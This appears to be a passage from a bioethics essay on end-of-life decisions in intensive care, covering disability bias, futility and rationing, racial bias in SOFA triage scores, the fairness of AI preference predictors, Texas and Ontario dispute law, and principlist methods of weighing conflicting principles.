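### How well can outsiders judge a disabled person's life?

Quality-of-life scores and judgments of futility are especially risky if the people making them misjudge what disabled lives are like. *Physicians' Perceptions Of People With Disability And Their Health Care* (Iezzoni, Rao and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 714 American doctors, 82.4% of whom thought that people with significant disability have a worse quality of life than other people. That figure combines "a little worse" with "a lot worse", the question did not distinguish between disabilities, and the survey did not sample intensive care specialists. Still, *Disability, Quality of Life, and Vitalism in End-of-Life Care* (Stahl, 2025)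 cites decades of research in which disabled people rate their quality of life about as highly as other people rate theirs.

According to *Surrogate Wars* (Fiester, 2025), 92% of patients with a severe spinal cord injury were glad to be alive, but only 18% of physicians expected to feel that way if it happened to them.

This gap has several possible explanations. People may discover that life with a disability is better than they feared, or their goals may change. *Delayed Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Treatment in Disorders of Consciousness* suggests that some patients and surrogates may also persuade themselves that a long, hard recovery must have been worth it. Researchers also cannot interview people who refused treatment and died. But none of these explanations gives a doctor good reason to trust her own guess over the patient's report.

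*I'm Happy, Considering What I've Been Through* reports interviews with nine people two years after an acute brain injury, including four for whom doctors had withheld life-sustaining treatment. They differed greatly in how they saw their lives, and their disability did not always predict their answers. A model that groups death and severe disability together as a "poor outcome" hides this variation.

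Mr A had never lived in a nursing home when he said he didn't want to. His daughter could ask whether he had visited friends in one or was only repeating a common fear. The answer would help her judge how well informed his preference was, but it wouldn't entitle his doctors to replace his judgment with theirs.

Stahl describes a case in which a doctor seems to have presented a judgment about quality of life as one about futility. Michael Hickson, a Texan with quadriplegia, blindness and a brain injury, caught COVID-19 in 2020, and his doctors decided not to put him on a ventilator. In a conversation his wife recorded, a doctor called aggressive treatment futile because Hickson had little quality of life. She asked whether the doctor meant the paralysis and brain injury, and he said yes. The hospital could not discuss the case publicly, and nobody knows whether Hickson would have survived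 on a ventilator.

Texas later barred doctors and ethics committees from using their own judgments about quality of life to override a request to continue treatment. Stahl supports resisting this kind of bias but doesn't accept vitalism, the view that every life must go on for as long as possible. A disabled patient may think doctors undervalue her life and still refuse a ventilator. Doctors who always gave in to relatives' demands could end up treating some disabled patients inhumanely.

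### Is the treatment useless, or does someone else need the bed?

Suppose Mr A would want to continue treatment with a 10% chance of survival. Then another patient arrives who has a 60% chance with intensive care and none without it, and no bed is free anywhere in the region. If doctors faced 100 such pairs of patients, continuing to treat the patients like Mr A would save 10 lives, while giving their beds to the new arrivals would save 60.

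This is a serious argument for giving the bed to the other patient, but Mr A's treatment still gives him the same chance, with the same discomfort, as it did an hour earlier. If his doctors stop it, they do so for the other patient's sake.

Calling this "futility" would deceive his daughter. She would think that nothing more could help her father, when the hospital had decided that his chance was worth less than someone else's. She would have no reason to ask whether another hospital had a bed, whether the other patient's 60% was reliable, or why the region had so few beds. The hospital would not have to defend its choice, and she might later blame his death on his lungs rather than on a shortage that better planning could have prevented. Doctors can test their own reasons by asking whether they would continue treatment if the next bed were empty, because a yes means they are rationing.

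According to *KAISEN* (2026), critical care teams use mortality scores both to allocate resources and to guide conversations with families about the goals of treatment. A doctor who has just used the 10% figure to decide who needs a bed least may then mention it to the daughter as if it concerned only her father. It would be safer to decide first whether treatment is right for Mr A and, if it is, to discuss the bed separately.

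People disagree about whether scarcity may count when a patient already has the bed. Mr A's family may feel that the hospital promised to see his treatment through, and patients might become afraid to enter intensive care. But if withdrawing and withholding are equivalent when other things are equal, arriving first doesn't by itself give Mr A a stronger claim. "First come, first served" also favours people who live near a hospital or fell ill earlier. The better view is that scarcity may count, provided the shortage is real, the rule is public and applies to everyone, and doctors tell the family the true reason.

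### What did the pandemic triage scores get wrong?

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many American states prepared public rules of this kind, known as crisis standards of care. Most relied on SOFA, though its designers did not intend it for deciding who gets a ventilator. Some plans covered patients already in intensive care. Sarkar and colleagues report that guidelines from New York and Michigan proposed a SOFA score of 12 as a possible cut-off for continuing intensive care, and a review of treatment for patients whose scores stayed between 8 and 11.

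Miller, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, tested three triage plans on the records of 95,549 Black and White patients. Black patients died less often than White patients with the same SOFA score. One possible reason is that SOFA uses creatinine to measure kidney function, and creatinine is higher on average in Black patients than in White patients whose kidneys work equally well. The researchers had to raise the cut-off for Black patients by two points to equalise the odds of death among those with priority. They then counted how many Black patients' admissions had wrongly missed top priority, the only level that would get a bed in a severe shortage.

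| Where the plan was developed | SOFA score for top priority | Black patients' admissions that wrongly missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | 0 to 5 | 15.6% |
| New York | 0 to 7 | 9.0% |
| Maryland | 0 to 8 | 6.5% |

These percentages show how much the harm from the same biased score can depend on the cut-off. They are not percentages of people who would have died, since no hospital in the study was applying the plans. In *The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes*, Black COVID-19 patients at one healthcare system had higher SOFA scores but no significant difference in hospital deaths, which fits with the score exaggerating their risk.

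A later test was even less favorable to SOFA. Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care*, used records from 22 hospitals to simulate a severe surge. In the validation hospitals, SOFA had an AUC of 0.54 and New York's three score bands had an AUC of 0.51, where 0.5 is no better than chance. SOFA predicted that 13% of patients under 40 would die, but 5% did. For patients over 80, it predicted 14%, but 31% died.

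Many states had removed age from their plans after guidance from the federal Office for Civil Rights. When Hermsen and colleagues added age back, with each decade counting as much as 2.6 SOFA points, the AUC rose to 0.62. The gap between predicted and observed deaths also narrowed a little for Black patients, who tend to become critically ill at younger ages. Removing age, which was meant to protect older people, had therefore made predictions worse for younger people and may have added to racial bias.

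This is a good argument for using age to predict survival, but not for valuing older people's survival less. However, Hermsen and colleagues counted transfers to hospice as deaths, so some of the 31% may reflect decisions to stop treatment rather than the limits of treatment. Age may also be a less useful predictor in another kind of emergency. In *SOFA score performs worse than age for predicting mortality*, age predicted mortality better than SOFA for COVID-19 patients (AUC 0.795 versus 0.679), but worse for other intensive care patients (0.628 versus 0.735).

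Even an unbiased score would not make triage completely fair, because people in some communities are more likely to need intensive care. Miller and colleagues discuss reserving some beds for people from disadvantaged areas, or using social disadvantage to break ties. Both would move triage away from simply saving the most lives, and a hospital that adopts either should disclose this.

### Can an AI surrogate be fair to people of different cultures?

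Fairness is a different problem for a tool that predicts what a patient would have wanted. In *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making*, Ahmad (2025) asks what it would mean for such a tool to recommend do-not-resuscitate (DNR) orders fairly.

One common test of fairness would require equal rates of DNR recommendations for Black and White patients. But Black Americans are less likely to have DNR orders, partly because of distrust and partly because of different values. Forcing the rates to match would override some patients' wishes, while accepting the difference might preserve the effects of past mistreatment. Ahmad concludes that auditors need to know why the rates differ. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with his suggestion that audits might limit differences in outcomes between groups to 5%, since an accurate tool could exceed that limit because patients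 in different groups want different things.

Equal error rates are not enough either. Ahmad suggests penalising a mistaken DNR recommendation more heavily than a mistaken recommendation to resuscitate, which doctors and relatives can still reconsider. If developers treat the first mistake as nine times as bad, the tool should recommend a DNR order only when it estimates a more than 90% chance that the patient would want one. That protects people who want to be resuscitated, but it creates a new inequality. The estimate will rarely reach 90% for patients with few records, so those whose wishes doctors have failed to write down would receive the most unwanted resuscitation.

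Ahmad's deeper objection is that the idea of predicting one person's preference comes from a Western, individualist view of choice. In Confucian ethics, families often decide together, so it might be better for a tool to help relatives talk than to give a single answer. Islamic ethics regards life as a trust from God and values consultation among the family, the doctors and the patient. Hindu and Buddhist traditions emphasise duty, compassion and avoiding harm. Indigenous communities may claim authority over the data.

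These differences matter, but a tool that assigned beliefs to patients by religion could be as disrespectful as one that ignored religion. A Muslim patient may disagree with her imam, and a Chinese patient may not want his sons to decide. Ahmad accepts that a model built from a patient's own data would do better than one built from population data. People could also use an advance directive to record who should take part in the decision and which beliefs should guide it.

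Defenders of these tools can reply that human judgment is biased too, as the evidence on relatives' guesses and doctors' views of disability suggests. If a tool is less biased than the people who would otherwise decide, rejecting it for being imperfect could leave patients worse off.

This is a fair reply, but nobody has yet shown that any of these tools is less biased in decisions to withdraw treatment. Many models learn from records of the same human decisions. A widely used model can also repeat one mistake in hundreds of hospitals, while a family unhappy with one doctor can ask for another opinion. But a hospital can test a model much more thoroughly than a doctor's intuition. It can run thousands of past cases through the model, change only the patient's age or ethnicity, and see whether the estimate changes. Mr A's hospital could do this with its own model before anyone mentions another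 10% to a family, and it would need to include the patients whose treatment its doctors had stopped.

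## Where do the principles conflict?

Two principles conflict when each gives the doctors a good reason for a different decision and the doctors can't act on both. People can disagree about a patient without such a conflict. If Mr A's daughter wants a tracheostomy that he would have refused, respect for autonomy favours stopping treatment, and non-maleficence probably does too. AI tools can create or worsen at least five conflicts between the principles.

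### A family asks for treatment that doctors judge futile

A 68-year-old woman has been unconscious on a ventilator for three weeks after a stroke. The hospital's AI model and her doctors both estimate her chance of waking and leaving hospital at about 1%. She often told her son that she would want any chance at all, and he asks the doctors to continue treatment.

Respect for autonomy favours continuing treatment, while the doctors appeal to non-maleficence. The son's best argument is that his mother will certainly die if the ventilator is withdrawn, so whether a 1% chance is worth taking depends on her values, which she has told him. The doctors can answer that a right to refuse treatment is not a right to make other people provide it, especially if they believe they are only causing harm. *Everything has been tried and his heart can’t recover…* (Yim, Hashmi and colleagues, 2022) describes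 an Ontario doctor who considered his patient's treatment a form of torture. But the argument from harm is weakest for patients who feel nothing. If the woman is deeply unconscious, the ventilator may be pointless without hurting her, and the doctors would need another reason to stop, such as her dignity or the needs of other patients.

In *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, Sinead Prince and colleagues discuss three ways to settle such disputes and ask how AI could help with each.

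On a patient-centred approach, treatment is futile only if it cannot achieve what the patient wants from it, so the patient or surrogate decides. Mistakes about the patient's prognosis and wishes are still possible. Prince and colleagues suggest software that sets out the patient's prognosis and goals, the points on which doctors and relatives agree, and any factual errors. This would make doctors less likely to overstate their certainty and relatives less likely to overestimate the patient's chances. A personalised preference predictor could help check the surrogate's account of what the patient wanted.

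A reasonableness-based approach limits what patients can demand. Doctors may refuse to give antibiotics for a virus, because the drugs can't work. They may also refuse a treatment that has a tiny chance of success and will very probably cause serious harm. More accurate predictions would help to identify such requests, but Prince and colleagues accept that a model cannot determine how small a chance is too small.

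A procedural approach focuses on how people reach the decision. Hospitals warn families early about what to expect, and if a dispute still arises, they follow agreed steps, such as review by an ethics committee and an attempt to transfer the patient. Critics object that a committee may only replace one group of doctors with another. Prince and colleagues think AI could do some of the administrative work, or propose a first settlement before the dispute reaches a committee or court. They mention Family Winner, a program that divides a divorcing couple's disputed items according to how each partner scores them. Keeping a patient on a ventilator can't be divided this way. The closest compromise is a time-limited trial of treatment, which doctors can offer without software.

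Prince and colleagues set several conditions for using AI in these decisions. The AI must be at least as accurate as the alternatives, and developers should test it on local patients. Accuracy alone isn't enough, because patients may prefer to have a relative decide even if the relative is wrong more often. Doctors or courts must keep final responsibility. Developers should give less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions may have influenced, and hospitals should check whether the tool reduces disputes.

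These conditions are sensible, but a hospital whose tool meets all of them must still choose between the three approaches. A hospital that puts medical opinion first would treat the 1% as a strong reason to stop, while one that puts the patient's wishes first would give the figure to her son to consider. Prince and colleagues also recognise that a model's prediction may act as a third opinion in a dispute that already has two.

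### Can a survey show which requests are reasonable?

For the reasonableness-based approach, Prince and colleagues propose that a hospital survey its local community about values and trade-offs at the end of life. An AI model would then compare each dispute with the survey results and estimate whether the disagreement was reasonable. The main attraction is openness, because doctors already judge whether requests are reasonable, often by standards they never state, while a family could at least read and challenge a published survey.

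Suppose 1,000 residents respond, and 50 of them would want a ventilator for a 1% chance of recovery. Most of the patients affected by the hospital's rule will come from those 50, because the other 950 would not want the treatment and their families will usually not ask for it. We should therefore expect low public support for the disputed requests whether or not they are reasonable, so the hospital can't conclude that they are unreasonable just because 95% of people wouldn't make them.

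Ontario's Consent and Capacity Board, a tribunal that settles disputes about treating people who can't decide for themselves, made a similar mistake. It rejected evidence of a patient's religious beliefs because her Church held different ones. In *Scardoni v Hawryluck* (2004), a judge of the Ontario Superior Court of Justice ruled that this was an error. By the same reasoning, a patient's values need not match those of her neighbours.

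The result of a survey would also depend on the question. It could ask whether people would want the treatment themselves, whether a hospital should provide it to someone who wants it, or whether the public should pay for it. One person could reasonably answer "no", "yes" and "only up to a point". The second question is the most useful for judging whether a request is reasonable. If hardly anyone thought a hospital should offer bowel surgery to a permanently unconscious patient, even one who had asked for it in advance, doctors would have better grounds for refusing than their own opinion.

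The public has the most authority over the third question, because its money is at stake and the same limit can apply to everyone. But a limit on spending rests on justice, and it would not show that the woman's wish was unreasonable.

### How do Texas and Ontario settle these disputes?

The Texas Health and Safety Code's *Procedure if Not Effectuating Directive or Treatment Decision for Certain Patients* (2023) covers patients who cannot make or communicate decisions. If a doctor refuses to continue treatment that a surrogate has requested, an ethics or medical committee must review the refusal. The doctor cannot sit on the committee, and treatment continues during the review. The surrogate may bring relatives and a lawyer to the meeting and must receive written reasons for the decision.

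If the committee agrees with the doctor, the hospital must continue treatment for 25 days while staff look for another doctor or hospital willing to take over. If a tracheostomy or feeding tube would make another hospital more likely to accept the patient, staff must sometimes perform that procedure first, and the 25 days start afterward. A court can extend the period only if it finds a reasonable expectation of locating a willing doctor or hospital. According to the Texas Medical Association's *'Fighting Our Best'*, before legislators amended the law in 2023, families got only 48 hours' notice of the committee's meeting, and treatment had to continue for only ten days after it. Families now get seven days' notice.

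The committee may not judge the patient's quality of life, but it must consider, among other things, whether treatment will cause severe physical pain that its benefit does not outweigh. Weighing that benefit seems to require some view of the life that treatment would preserve.

Ontario law starts from consent. In the Supreme Court of Canada's *Cuthbertson v. Rasouli* (2013), doctors wanted to withdraw life support from Hassan Rasouli, whom they believed to be in a persistent vegetative state, but his wife refused to consent. Five of the seven judges held that the doctors needed her consent, even if they saw no medical benefit in continuing. If the doctors thought her refusal was against his best interests, they had to apply to the Consent and Capacity Board. The two dissenting judges thought that Ontario's consent legislation did not cover withdrawal or entitle anyone to treatment, and that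 the courts should settle such disputes.

Ontario's Health Care Consent Act requires a surrogate to follow any applicable wish the patient expressed while capable. Otherwise the surrogate must act in the patient's best interests, which include the patient's values as well as the expected benefits and harms. The Consent and Capacity Board can replace the surrogate's judgment with its own. A surrogate who then ignores the Board's directions loses the authority to decide.

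| | Texas | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews the dispute | A hospital's ethics or medical committee | An independent tribunal, with a right of appeal to a court |
| Main question | Is the treatment medically inappropriate? | What did the patient want or, if nobody knows, what is in their best interests? |
| Timing | Seven days' notice, then 25 days of treatment if the committee backs the doctor | A hearing within seven days and a decision within a day of its end |
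| If the surrogate still objects | Doctors may stop after the 25 days | Doctors may stop only if the tribunal rules against the surrogate |

If the woman in the example had clearly asked for a ventilator in this condition, Ontario's Board would have to respect that wish. A Texas committee could still find the treatment inappropriate, and her doctors could stop it about a month after notifying her son of the meeting. But her actual words might not bind the Ontario Board. In *Scardoni*, the judge agreed that a general wish to be kept alive in all circumstances, expressed years earlier, was not specific enough, though it still counted towards the patient's best interests.

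*Ethical failings of CPSO policy and the health care consent act* argues that Ontario's Act and a 2015 policy of the province's medical regulator left doctors no room to consider anything except autonomy. But the Board often rules against surrogates. Yim and colleagues examined 41 end-of-life cases in the Board's archive up to 2018 in which someone had spoken of "doing everything", and the Board ruled against life-prolonging treatment in 26 of them.

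Ontario's procedure is clearly fairer, because the reviewers don't work for the hospital and can decide the merits of the dispute. Texas gives doctors more protection against having to indefinitely provide treatment they think is wrong. In the Institute for Public Accuracy's *Changes to Texas End-of-Life Procedures*, the legal scholar Thaddeus Pope says other American states have increasingly limited doctors' power to stop treatment over a family's objections.

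English judges have tried to separate the question of what is in a patient's best interests from the question of what treatment is clinically appropriate. Viggers, in *No "clinical decision" exemption from best interests*, describes the case of Robert Barnor, a 68-year-old man with irreversible brain damage, whose hospital stopped his dialysis as a "clinical decision". In 2026 the Court of Appeal held that unresolved disputes of this kind should go to the Court of Protection to decide what is in the patient's best interests. But the court cannot compel doctors to give treatment they consider clinically inappropriate, according to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Is there space for clinical decision-making in relation to incapacitated adults?* A family could therefore win the argument about best interests and still not get the treatment. Evangelicals Now's *Court questions* (2026) reported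 in August that the UK Supreme Court was to consider whether the health service has a duty to bring such disputes to court.

### When the dispute is about facts

In 11 of the 41 Ontario cases, the Board knew what the patient had wanted. All 11 surrogates asked for life-sustaining treatment, but only three of the patients had wanted it. The Board ruled for treatment in those three cases and against it in the other eight.

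Respect for autonomy favoured stopping treatment in the eight cases, although they might have looked like conflicts between autonomy and medical judgment because the surrogate spoke for the patient. Few disputes reach a tribunal, so the proportion in which autonomy favours stopping may be very different among those that don't. Better evidence of the patients' wishes could have settled some of the eight cases much sooner.

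Other disputes depend on the diagnosis. One daughter told the Board that her father responded to his family and that some of his doctors' conclusions were wrong. Further tests might settle such a disagreement, but they would not have settled every case. Seven surrogates believed that prolonging life was more important than relieving suffering, and they could accept the doctors' prognosis without changing their minds.

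### A predictor expects refusal, but recovery is likely

A 45-year-old man with severe pneumonia is sedated on a ventilator, and a model estimates an 85% chance that he will go home in much the same condition as before his illness. He has no advance directive and no family. A preference predictor classifies him as someone who would refuse ventilation.

Beneficence favours continuing treatment, but respect for autonomy seems to favour stopping if an AI predicts that the patient would refuse it. A patient who can decide for himself may refuse a ventilator even if it would certainly save him, and he shouldn't lose that right when he falls unconscious. If the prediction is right, doctors who continue treatment are forcing on him something he would have refused.

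But a prediction that he would refuse treatment does not count as his refusal. If the doctors continue, he will probably wake and can decide for himself, whereas stopping would be final.

The prediction that he would refuse is also more likely to be wrong than it sounds, because few people refuse treatment with such good odds. Suppose that 2% of patients like him would refuse. The predictor correctly identifies 80% of them and wrongly classes 10% of the others as refusing. Among 1,000 patients, it would predict refusal for 16 of the 20 who would refuse and 98 of the 980 who would accept. Only 16 of its 114 predicted refusals, or 14%, would be correct. Most of those 114 patients would accept treatment, so autonomy and beneficence would both favour continuing it.

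If he had refused ventilation in advance, the principles would really conflict. Even then, he might have expected a much worse outcome when he refused. Ontario's Board may let a surrogate depart from a refusal if the patient would probably accept the treatment now because its likely result is significantly better than anyone would have expected when he expressed the wish. Under this rule, a good prognosis is evidence of what he would choose now and does not override his autonomy.

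### Waiting reduces mistakes but prolongs suffering

A woman is still in a coma five days after a cardiac arrest, with only one sign of severe brain injury. Another week of treatment would make a mistaken withdrawal less likely, but her husband says she dreaded a drawn-out death, and the nurses think she is in distress when they clear her airway.

Non-maleficence supports both stopping treatment and waiting. Stopping too soon could kill someone who would have recovered, and waiting could prolong the suffering of someone who will not. The case for waiting is that doctors can still stop treatment next week, but they can't restart it after the patient has died. The case against waiting is that many patients bear the burden so that a few can benefit. Suppose doctors treat 100 such patients for another week and find that five are recovering. The other 95 have spent a total of 665 more days in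 intensive care, or 133 days for each recovery.

How bad those days are is partly a factual question. If she is completely unaware, they may do her very little harm, though they are still hard on her husband. If she can feel pain, doctors can give her more sedation, but that may make it harder to tell whether she is recovering. A reliable test of awareness would therefore ease this conflict as much as a better prediction of survival would. Some conflict would remain, because people could still disagree about how much suffering in 95 patients is acceptable for the sake of five.

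### The most accurate model is less fair or harder to explain

In an invented example, a hospital is choosing between two models that predict death. Model X makes fewer mistakes overall, but more of them affect patients from a minority group. There are 1,000 patients who would survive if treatment continued, and the table shows how many of them each model wrongly predicts will die.

| | Model X | Model Y |
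|---|---|---|
| 900 survivors from the majority | 18 (2%) | 36 (4%) |
| 100 survivors from the minority | 10 (10%) | 4 (4%) |
| Total | 28 | 40 |

Non-maleficence favours model X, which puts 12 fewer people at risk of losing treatment that would save them. Model Y would protect six minority patients by endangering 18 others, who have done nothing to deserve it. However, minority patients have a strong complaint of justice against model X. They would face five times the risk, perhaps because hospitals had kept poorer records about people like them, and everyone else would benefit.

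The hospital could avoid some of the harm by using model X but never counting its prediction as a reason to stop a minority patient's treatment. This would prevent harm from the ten errors in the minority, though not from the 18 in the majority. But more minority patients would endure treatment that could not save them, so the hospital would replace one unequal burden with another.

An accurate model may be one that nobody can explain. Prince and colleagues think that accuracy can sometimes outweigh transparency, partly because an accurate prognosis helps patients make choices that fit their values. But they also cite research suggesting that a lack of transparency is a major cause of disputes over whether treatment is futile. A family that already distrusts the doctors has little reason to accept an unexplained prognosis, however accurate the model has been.

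There may be no conflict here either, if an explainable model predicts as well as the opaque one at this hospital. Prince and colleagues mention one that accurately predicted death among ventilated patients in Taiwan.

### A small chance for one patient costs another a bed

A woman with lung failure depends on the region's only available machine for adding oxygen to the blood outside the body. She has a 15% chance of survival and wants to continue treatment. A man then arrives who has a 70% chance of survival with the machine and almost none without it.

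Beneficence and respect for autonomy favour continuing the woman's treatment, while justice favours giving the man the machine. Her best argument is that no seriously ill patient could rely on doctors who may withdraw their treatment whenever someone with better odds arrives. But the man can say that he needs the machine just as much, and that leaving it with her is also a decision about who lives. Justice can also support more than one choice, since giving him the machine would probably save more lives, while drawing lots would give them an equal chance of getting it.

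Prince and colleagues think AI could help by estimating costs and outcomes, though people would have to choose the standard of fairness. They suggest a possible index that ranks patients by cost and by likelihood of success, then multiplies the two ranks. An invented example, in which the lowest score has priority, shows a problem with this index.

| | Chance of success | Cost | Ranks multiplied |
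|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | 60% | $50,000 | 1 × 3 = 3 |
| Patient 2 | 59% | $49,000 | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| Patient 3 | 10% | $10,000 | 3 × 1 = 3 |

Patients 1 and 2 are almost identical, but patient 2 is ranked last, behind someone with a 10% chance. Ranks show only the order of patients, not the size of the differences between them, so a tiny difference can decide who gets treated.

The legal procedures offer little help with scarcity. Texas does not require a hospital to exceed its resources, but neither the factors it lists for its committees nor those Ontario lists for best interests include another patient's need. A doctor who wants the machine for the man therefore has an incentive to argue that it no longer helps the woman, even if it does.

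### Earlier wishes against present ones

A single principle can also support opposite decisions. At 70, a woman signs a directive refusing ventilation if she develops dementia. At 78 she has dementia and seems content. She catches pneumonia and tells her doctors that she doesn't want to die. Respect for autonomy could support following either her directive or her present wish.

Respect for autonomy could mean following the directive, because she wrote it for a time when she could no longer judge for herself. It could also mean listening to her now, because she is the one who will live or die, and at 70 she could only imagine what dementia would be like. Both interpretations are based on her autonomy, so giving autonomy priority over the other principles would not decide between them.

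Ontario law settles part of this conflict. Later wishes override earlier ones, but only if the person was capable when expressing them. If she had changed her mind at 72, her new wish would have prevailed. At 78, if she can no longer understand the decision, her directive still binds her surrogate as long as it applies to the circumstances.

A preference predictor would face the same problem. Prince and colleagues cite research suggesting that about 30% of patients' preferences about end-of-life care change over time. A model trained on decades of a woman's messages would mostly reflect what she thought before she fell ill. Developers could give her recent messages more weight, but they would then be deciding which of her wishes should count, and her family might never know about that choice.

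## How can the principles be weighed in a real decision?

Mrs B, an invented patient, is 68 and has been in a coma since her heart stopped five days ago. The sedatives have worn off. She has only one of the six signs of severe brain injury in the European guidelines, a high blood level of a protein that damaged nerve cells release, so her prognosis is indeterminate. An outcome prediction model gives her a 4% chance of recovering her independence, but its developers trained it on data from hospitals where doctors often withdraw treatment early. A preference predictor gives an 80% chance that she would refuse life with severe dependence. She has no advance directive, and her husband wants treatment to continue. The unit is busy but has a free bed.

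Her doctors could continue treatment indefinitely, withdraw it today, or agree on a time-limited trial. Each choice goes against at least one principle, and principlism has no fixed ranking of the principles. Ethicists have proposed methods for deciding, all of which draw partly on the work of W. D. Ross.

### Ross's duties

Ross's list of duties is longer than Beauchamp and Childress's four principles. Compost Collective's *Health Care Ethics* (2025) gives his seven duties as keeping promises, making up for past wrongs, gratitude, justice, beneficence, self-improvement and non-maleficence.

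When two of these duties conflict, the outweighed duty still counts. Furlan, in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, explains that some philosophers therefore prefer the term "pro tanto" (as far as this goes) to "prima facie", which suggests that the duty only seemed to exist. If Mrs B's doctors treat her for another week that she would have hated, they may be right to do so, but they still have a reason to regret it and to make the week as easy for her as they can.

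Ross's list also includes duties that the four principles can leave out. Suppose a doctor promised Mrs B's husband on day two that nobody would decide anything before day ten. Ross would count that promise as a reason against withdrawing treatment today, whatever the prognosis. *The Principlist Paradigm and the Problem of the False Negative* describes clinicians who overlooked their duties to express regret, apologise and make amends to a patient, and attributes this partly to training that treats the four principles as the only template.

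### Making a principle more precise

The philosopher Henry Richardson proposed specification in a 1990 paper, *Specifying Norms as a Way to Resolve Concrete Ethical Problems*. Specifying a principle means adding clauses about what someone must do, when, how, why, and to whom. In Furlan's summary, the added clauses must be relevant and substantial, and anyone who fully satisfies the new rule must also satisfy the original principle. For example, "respect autonomy" might become "doctors must follow a patient's advance directive once the patient has lost capacity".

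Beauchamp, in *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms in Bioethics*, gives the example of a doctor who also does research. She owes her present patients the best care and future patients new knowledge. One specification forbids doctors to use their own patients as research subjects. Another allows it if the doctor tells the patients about both roles and any conflict of interest. The second rule adds a duty of disclosure that was not explicit in either principle, and it lets her meet both obligations.

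Specification can remove a conflict between principles. If respect for autonomy means following a refusal that the patient actually made, Mrs B's doctors can treat her for another week without infringing the principle, because she made no such refusal. But someone could instead specify it as "do what the patient would most probably want", and the conflict might return. Furlan reports the objection that nobody can choose between such versions without first deciding which principle should give way. The objection is fair, so anyone who specifies a principle should explain why they chose that version.

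### Testing rules against cases

One way to defend a specification is reflective equilibrium, a method from the philosopher John Rawls. Beauchamp describes it as starting with the moral judgments we are most confident in and least suspect of bias, then adjusting principles and judgments until they support each other, with neither always taking priority.

Suppose Mrs B's hospital adopts the rule "never withdraw treatment for a poor neurological prognosis unless the patient has at least two signs of severe brain injury". The rule fits the judgment that doctors shouldn't end a life on weak evidence. But if a patient with only one sign had been in a coma for a year, hardly anyone would say that her doctors could never stop treatment. So the hospital adds an exception for patients who remain unconscious for a long time. The rule can also correct a judgment, because a doctor who usually stops treatment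 on day three because "they never wake up" would have to give up that habit.

Furlan defends the view that no finite set of rules can capture morality. If that is true, there will always be another patient whom the rules don't fit. The hospital's rule could still give the right answer for most patients, as long as doctors may depart from it and have to explain why.

A more serious danger is that everyone involved shares the same mistake. In *Principlism, common morality and the normative independence of biomedical ethics*, Annoni (2026) warns that reflective equilibrium may only combine the views of people already inside the system. Doctors who have withdrawn treatment early for twenty years may have rules and judgments that are consistent with each other but too pessimistic. They would need evidence from hospitals that kept treating such patients, and should also listen to survivors and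 relatives.

### Putting the principles in order

Ranking gives the principles a fixed order. In a strict, or "lexical", ranking, doctors must fully satisfy the first principle before they consider the second. Furlan describes several rankings. The philosopher Tristram Engelhardt put autonomy above beneficence, while Bernard Gert, Charles Culver and K. Danner Clouser gave non-maleficence a partial priority. Robert Veatch put principles that don't depend on consequences, such as justice and respect for autonomy, above those concerned with good and bad results. He allowed balancing within each group but not between the two.

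If the principles are ranked, families and doctors can know in advance which comes first, and a doctor can't quietly reorder them to suit the answer she prefers. But under a strict ranking, avoiding a trivial breach of a higher principle can outweigh an enormous benefit under a lower one. A ranking also doesn't help when one principle supports both choices, as respect for autonomy does when a patient's earlier and present wishes differ.

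### Balancing and its six conditions

According to *Compassionate Principlism*, Beauchamp and Childress use specification mainly to develop policies, and balancing to judge particular cases. In their example of balancing, a doctor has promised to take her son to the library, but a patient needs her to stay at work. She considers how urgently her son needs to go, whether they could go later, and whether another doctor could take over. If the patient will probably die without her, she should stay.

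To limit how much depends on the doctor's own impressions, Beauchamp and Childress set six conditions for infringing one principle in order to follow another. *Challenging Operations*, an ethical framework for humanitarian aid workers, lists them from the 2009 edition of the textbook:

1. There are good reasons for acting on the principle that prevails rather than the one infringed.
2. The aim that justifies the infringement has a realistic prospect of success.
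3. No morally better alternative is available.
4. The infringement is the smallest that will achieve the aim.
5. The doctors have reduced any bad effects of the infringement as far as possible.
6. They have treated everyone affected impartially.

The third and fourth conditions overlap. *Necessity and least infringement conditions in public health ethics* argues that the requirements of necessity and least infringement are logically equivalent in a similar list for public health that Childress helped to write. If a smaller infringement would achieve the same aim, a better alternative exists. Asking both questions can still be useful, because the third prompts doctors to look for a different plan, while the fourth prompts them to reduce the infringement in the plan they have.

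### Are the principles only a checklist?

Clouser and Gert coined the word "principlism" in 1990 to criticise the four-principles approach. Annoni quotes the criticism that the principles "provide a guide only when no guide is needed". Clouser and Gert argued that a real moral principle summarises a theory, so someone unsure how to apply Mill's principle of utility can go back to utilitarianism for an answer. The four principles, they said, come from different and incompatible theories, so a doctor has no single theory to consult and can pick whichever principle suits her.

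Beauchamp replies that the principles were always meant as starting points, and that he and Childress have insisted since 1979 that more specific rules are needed. He also doubts that any system could anticipate every conflict or settle it mechanically. Annoni thinks this reply explains how the principles acquire content but not why anyone should accept the result. A doctor who weighs the principles is advocate, arbiter and judge in her own case, and Beauchamp and Childress require her to be impartial without saying what impartiality is.

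Gert, Clouser and Culver offer a test of impartiality. The decision-maker first describes the case using only facts that everyone could understand, then asks what would happen if everybody knew that people were allowed to act this way in such cases. If all moral agents would favour allowing it, the act is strongly justified. If none would, it is unjustified, and if they would disagree, it is controversial.

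Suppose everybody knew that doctors could withdraw treatment on day five, over a husband's objection, based on one abnormal blood test and two computer predictions. Some people would be afraid to go to hospital. Others, who dread years of dependence, might be relieved. Withdrawing Mrs B's treatment today would therefore be controversial. That is a useful warning to her doctors, but it doesn't tell them what to do. They still need to use judgment, even though this thought experiment rests on a unified theory.

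Clouser and Gert also object that principlism confuses what morality requires with what it only encourages. They argue that everyone must avoid causing harm, but nobody has a general duty to do all the good they can. Even if people have no such duty to strangers, Mrs B's doctors took on a duty to help her when they admitted her, and Gert and colleagues accept that professionals have special duties of this kind.

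### Is balancing only intuition?

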